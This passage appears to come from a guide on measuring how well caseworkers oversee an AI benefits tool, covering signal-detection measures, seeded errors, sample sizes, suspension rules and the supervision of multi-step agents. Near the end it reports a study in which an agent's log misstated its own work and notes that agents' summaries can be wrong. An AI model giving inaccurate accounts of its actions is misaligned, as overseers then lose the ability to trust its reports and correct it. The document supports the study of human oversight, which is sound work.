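A d′ of zero would mean caseworkers could not tell wrong outputs from right ones. Here c measures how much evidence of a mistake they need before they reject an output. If c were zero, they would accept wrong outputs at the same rate as they rejected right ones. A c of 1.27 means they reject an output only when the evidence against it is strong.

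Whether they are too reluctant depends on the harm that each mistake does. As before, *q* is the chance that an output is wrong, *A* the harm of accepting a wrong one and *R* the harm of rejecting a right one. In the standard model, the value of c that minimises harm is

c\* = ln[(1 − q)R / (qA)] / d′

If both mistakes are equally harmful, c\* is about 1.5, so these caseworkers reject slightly too readily. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as harmful as a wrong rejection, c\* is zero. With c at zero, equally skilled caseworkers would catch about 77 of the 100 errors but also reject about 205 right answers. Their accuracy would fall from 91% to 77%, yet the total harm would fall by more than a third. An office that tracked only accuracy would mistake this improvement for a failure. It would also miss the problem Benk and Miller found, in which a display changes c without changing accuracy.

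In a small test, caseworkers may catch every error, which would make z(H), the z-score of their hit rate, infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds one half to the number of errors caught and one to the total number of errors. A hit rate of 10/10 then becomes 10.5/11, or about 95%.

### Which answers the AI changed

Some of the 70 accepted errors may be mistakes that caseworkers would have made anyway. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They leave out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI. Two measures remain:

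relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the caseworkers had recorded their own answers before seeing the tool's. Their first answers were wrong on 180 claims the tool got right, and they corrected 160, so their relative AI reliance is 160/180 ≈ 89%. Their first answers were right on 60 claims the tool got wrong, and they kept 30, so their relative self-reliance is 30/60 = 50%. Of the 70 tool errors they accepted, 30 replaced a right first answer, and in the other 40 the first answer was already wrong. A better screen might help caseworkers keep some of those 30 right answers, but they need training in the benefit rules to avoid the other 40 errors.

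A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures, but a low score is not always a fault. A caseworker who sensibly follows a more accurate tool because they can't spot its errors would have a relative self-reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept such a score when a tool's errors are random and undetectable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. It distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

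For numerical estimates, the office can use the weight of advice, the measure from the pathology experiment. The weight alone does not show whether the advice helped. If the tool's figure of £1,000 moves a caseworker's estimate of an overpayment from £400 to £700, the change is an improvement if the true figure is £900 and a mistake if it is £400. The office should therefore calculate the average weight separately for claims where the tool was closer to the truth than the caseworker's first estimate and claims where it was further away.

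Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three definitions of it. Twenty of the studies tested novices, which is one reason an office cannot assume its own staff will catch errors at a published rate.

### Doctors who already agreed

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, show how far professionals' agreement with an AI can differ from its influence on them. They analysed about 15,000 decisions from four medical studies, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The paper reports 330 clinicians in total, although the groups it describes add up to 314.

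| Task | Clinicians | Final answer agreed with the AI | Changed their answer after seeing the AI's | "Appropriate reliance" score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 0.51 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 0.46 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 0.28 |

Most of the agreement came from doctors who had reached the AI's answer by themselves. The knee radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI 80% of the time, so each could have corrected some of the other's mistakes. But when a radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist usually kept the wrong answer. Campagner and colleagues measured this tendency as an odds ratio of 6.94, where 1 would mean that the radiologists kept and corrected such answers equally often. The same kind of ratio for giving up right answers to follow wrong advice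 was 0.02. Warning these radiologists against deference would have been the wrong remedy, because they needed encouragement to use the AI.

The last column understates how well the doctors used the AI. The score counts mistakes that doctors corrected and right answers that they kept against wrong advice. When a doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts only if the doctor became more confident. Such cases add nothing to the score if the radiologist was already fully confident, so 0.28 does not mean that the radiologists misused the AI in the other 72% of cases. The X-ray figures also come from only seven doctors and 12 images.

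### An unaided baseline

The benefits office should start by measuring how well caseworkers decide without the tool. Before switching the tool on, it can give them a random sample of claims and have a panel of experienced colleagues determine the right answers. If the tool is already in use, the office can hide its output for a random sample of claims.

In the example, the caseworkers' first answers were right on 780 of the 1,000 claims, so the office can compare accuracy of 78% for people alone, 90% for the tool alone and 91% for both together. *Measuring the Human Contribution* cites research in which people with AI beat people alone on average, but often did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. If the combined figure here were 86%, the caseworkers would be making decisions less accurate than the tool's own 90%, and the office would need to show that they were at least catching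 the tool's most harmful mistakes.

Asking caseworkers to decide every claim before they see the AI's recommendation would provide a baseline for their unaided accuracy, but it would change the procedure being tested, because deciding first affects how people respond to advice. If caseworkers normally see the recommendation at once, the office should test them that way and measure the baseline on separate claims.

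### Seeded errors

To learn how many errors caseworkers catch, the office needs a set of known errors. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, an expert would have to reread about 960 ordinary claim files to find 96 errors. At ten minutes a file, that would take 160 hours.

A cheaper method is to seed errors. The office takes closed claims in which an appeal or investigation has established the truth, changes the identifying details, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and puts them in the queue. It also adds disguised claims with correct recommendations so it can measure *F* as well as *H*. Dror and Wertheim tested fingerprint examiners in a similar way.

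*Human review*, part of the UK Information Commissioner's Office's audit guidance, advises organisations to test the review process on a sample of decisions and to log what reviewers considered. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information if they disagree with the AI. This would test whether caseworkers stand by a right answer. On a real claim, however, it could lead a caseworker to abandon a correct decision, so the office should use only disguised closed claims.

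The seeded errors should resemble the tool's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught misread digits far more often than errors about the reporting rules, so a test made up of misread digits would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an office should also report separately on errors that would leave a family without money and errors that would cost it a few pounds.

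The office can also use seeded claims to test for unequal treatment. It could prepare two versions of each claim that differ only in the claimant's name, attach the same wrong recommendation to both, and give them to different caseworkers. If caseworkers catch the error more often for one set of names, other differences between the claims cannot explain the gap.

### How many seeded errors are enough

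Let *p* be the true catch rate and *m* the margin of error. For 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The office doesn't know *p* in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.01 ≈ 96.

A small test can't show that misses are rare, even if caseworkers catch every error. If they missed 10% of errors, they would still have about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). With no misses in 30 errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is therefore nearly 10%. For *n* errors with no misses, the limit is about 3/*n*.

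| What the office wants to know | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| The catch rate, within 10 points | 96 |
| The catch rate, within 5 points | 384 |
| The difference between two groups' catch rates, within 10 points | 192 in each group |
| Whether the miss rate is below 10% | 29, with no misses |
| Whether the miss rate is below 5% | 59, with no misses |
| Whether the miss rate is below 1% | 299, with no misses |

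The office would need 48 weeks to reach 96 seeded errors at two a week, or 12 weeks at eight a week. It should spread them over many claims and caseworkers, because 96 answers about the same claim mostly show how hard that claim is. Results for individuals are far less certain. A caseworker who catches three errors out of ten could have a true catch rate from about 7% to 65%, a range too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

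### Override logs and later outcomes

Seeded errors reveal only the kinds of mistake the office thought to include. The log of recommendations and overrides covers every real claim, and the manager can compare its entries across groups each month. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers who automate hiring decisions to check for bias every month.

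One month may have too few cases to interpret. If caseworkers override two of 40 recommendations in one group and six of 40 in another, the rates are 5% and 15%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The manager should combine several months of figures before drawing a conclusion, and then read the files, since override rates can differ for reasons other than bias.

The office also needs to check some decisions against later evidence, which it can do every few months by adding appeals and new documents to the blind second reviews described earlier. It can use these reviews, but not seeded errors, to estimate *q*, the tool's real error rate. Later evidence will probably reveal wrongful suspensions sooner than wrongful payments, because people who lose money have a reason to complain.

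### A rule for suspending the tool

The office should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the tool. Otherwise, managers who have come to depend on it can find reasons to excuse a bad result. A useful figure is the number of wrongful suspensions that get past the caseworkers for every 100 that the tool recommends:

100 × q × (1 − H)

With an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 30%, seven claimants in 100 wrongly lose their payments. Suppose the office sets a limit of three in 100. In the test, caseworkers catch 80 of 96 seeded errors, which suggests a true catch rate between about 75% and 90%. Even at 75%, 2.5 wrongful suspensions per 100 claimants would get through, so the tool passes. If they catch 70, the catch rate could be from 63% to 81%, and between 1.9 and 3.7 would get through. The rule has to state what happens when the limit falls within that range. Since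 claimants bear the harm, there is a good argument for taking the tool out of use until the office can show that it meets the limit.

These figures assume that the tool's error rate is 10%. If an update doubles that rate, wrongful suspensions double too, even though the caseworkers are as careful as before. The rule should therefore require a new check after every update.

Turning the tool off completely could also do harm. In the example, caseworkers got 22% of claims wrong without the tool and 9% with it. Until the service passes another test, the office could switch off only the recommendations to suspend payments, or send each one to a blind second reader.

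Caseworkers are poorly placed to decide when to stop using an AI tool. In the heart-sound trial, few physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI was getting worse. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results across many cases for signs that the system has changed. The person responsible for systemic oversight needs the authority to suspend the tool.

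### When nobody knows the right answer

Testing reviewers with seeded errors requires a known right answer. A benefits file may contain one, but no one can be sure which of 400 applicants would be the best warehouse supervisor. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the standard can also be disputed. For example, a supplier might define fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority applicants, and it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer would have to accept that definition. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

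An employer can still test part of the review. It can plant factual mistakes, such as a one-day course that the tool has recorded as a forklift licence, and check whether reviewers catch them. For matters of judgement, it can have several experts assess the same applicants independently and use only the applicants they agree on. This leaves out the hardest decisions, so the results will probably be too favourable.

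The employer can also test recruiters without knowing the right decision for each applicant. It can give each closed application to different recruiters, with a high or low score attached at random. If recruiters interview 70% of applicants with the high score and 40% of the same applicants with the low one, the score changed the interview rate by 30 percentage points. The Anthropic experiment used the same principle. This measures the score's influence, but the employer must still judge whether the score is good enough to justify that influence.

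### Effects on staff and claimants

Reviewers who know a test is running may read more carefully until it ends. Secret testing would avoid this but could damage trust if staff found out. A reasonable compromise is to tell caseworkers that the queue always contains some seeded claims, without telling them which. If this makes them more careful all year, claimants benefit. The office should still compare how long caseworkers spend on seeded and ordinary claims, because a large difference would suggest they can recognise the seeded ones.

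Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries. They suggest that employers give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. But they warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. Caseworkers whose pay depended on their catch rate could raise that rate by rejecting more recommendations, including correct ones. Those judged on reading time could leave files open without reading them.

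Seeded claims must never affect a real person. The office should use invented claimants, block any payment or letter that follows from their claims, and remove the claims from its statistics and the supplier's training data. It should not put a wrong recommendation in a live claim and correct it later, because the correction might fail. Reviewing four seeded claims a week, two with wrong recommendations and two with right ones, would take 48 minutes at 12 minutes each, time that caseworkers could have spent on people waiting for a decision.

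### Whether caseworkers keep their skill

A catch rate can fall because caseworkers forget how to do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI. Their paper is a position paper with no experiment, and much of its evidence concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise.

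An office can find out by repeating the unaided baseline. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes a simple measure, which its authors have tried only in simulations. If Q(t) is a person's performance without AI at time *t*, the rate of change is

[Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

If caseworkers working unaided get 78% of claims right in January and 72% in July, their score has fallen by an average of one point a month. With 100 claims in each test, a six-point fall could easily be chance. With 400, it would be borderline statistically significant. An office with 20 caseworkers could reach 400 by giving each 20 claims per test.

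These tests would also give caseworkers some of the regular unaided practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. New caseworkers need it most because they may never have decided a claim without the tool.

A shorter check applies to single decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution* proposes that people hand in their work, lose access to the AI and then answer questions about what they submitted. It cites research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code worked. A caseworker could likewise be asked why a claimant's payments stopped and which document supports that reason. A caseworker who cannot answer probably approved the decision without judging the case themselves.

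### When an AI agent takes many steps

All of these tests assume that the tool makes one recommendation and a person responds. But an AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little direction. In the benefits office, it might request bank records, sort the deposits, calculate income, write to the claimant and suspend payments. If it takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will make at least one error in 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of claims.

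If a caseworker had to approve every step, 50 claims would require 1,000 approvals a week. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it impossible for people to approve each action as agents' tasks grow longer. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. In the benefits office, a person should approve any suspension of payments but need not approve how deposits are sorted.

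The errors a reviewer can catch depend on which stage of the work they review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later step. For example, a reviewer may rightly approve the plan "Check the claimant's bank records", but the agent may then open the account of someone with the same name. The office should therefore plant errors in the plan, the intermediate steps and the final report, and measure a catch rate for each. With 96 errors in each of the three, it would need 288 in total.

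Small studies suggest that people miss many of an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

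The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. An office that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success. With so few participants, these results justify little more than testing one's own display.

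Because an agent's account of its work can be wrong, Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing its summaries with the raw record of its actions. They also suggest testing the agent directly, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports the problem. They would test reviewers by watching ordinary use for warning signs: review times that stay the same as the agent's work becomes more complex, a falling rate of disagreement, and fewer requests for information when more is at stake. Each sign can have other causes. Disagreement also falls when the agent improves, for example, so the office still needs seeded errors to identify the cause.

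Scoring has to change too, because a reviewer can now interrupt work that would have turned out well. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors and penalizes both needless interventions and missed mistakes. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or substitutes another action, and it may intervene only once. The benefits office could test caseworkers the same way on a copy of its system, where no claimant would lose money. It should also record whether they repaired the mistake, since noticing a wrong suspension does little good if the caseworker cannot restart the payments.

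The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements for agents that have shown they are reliable. The calculation for misses also applies here. If the office stopped requiring approval for suspensions after 30 claims without an error, the agent could still be wrong about nearly one claim in ten.
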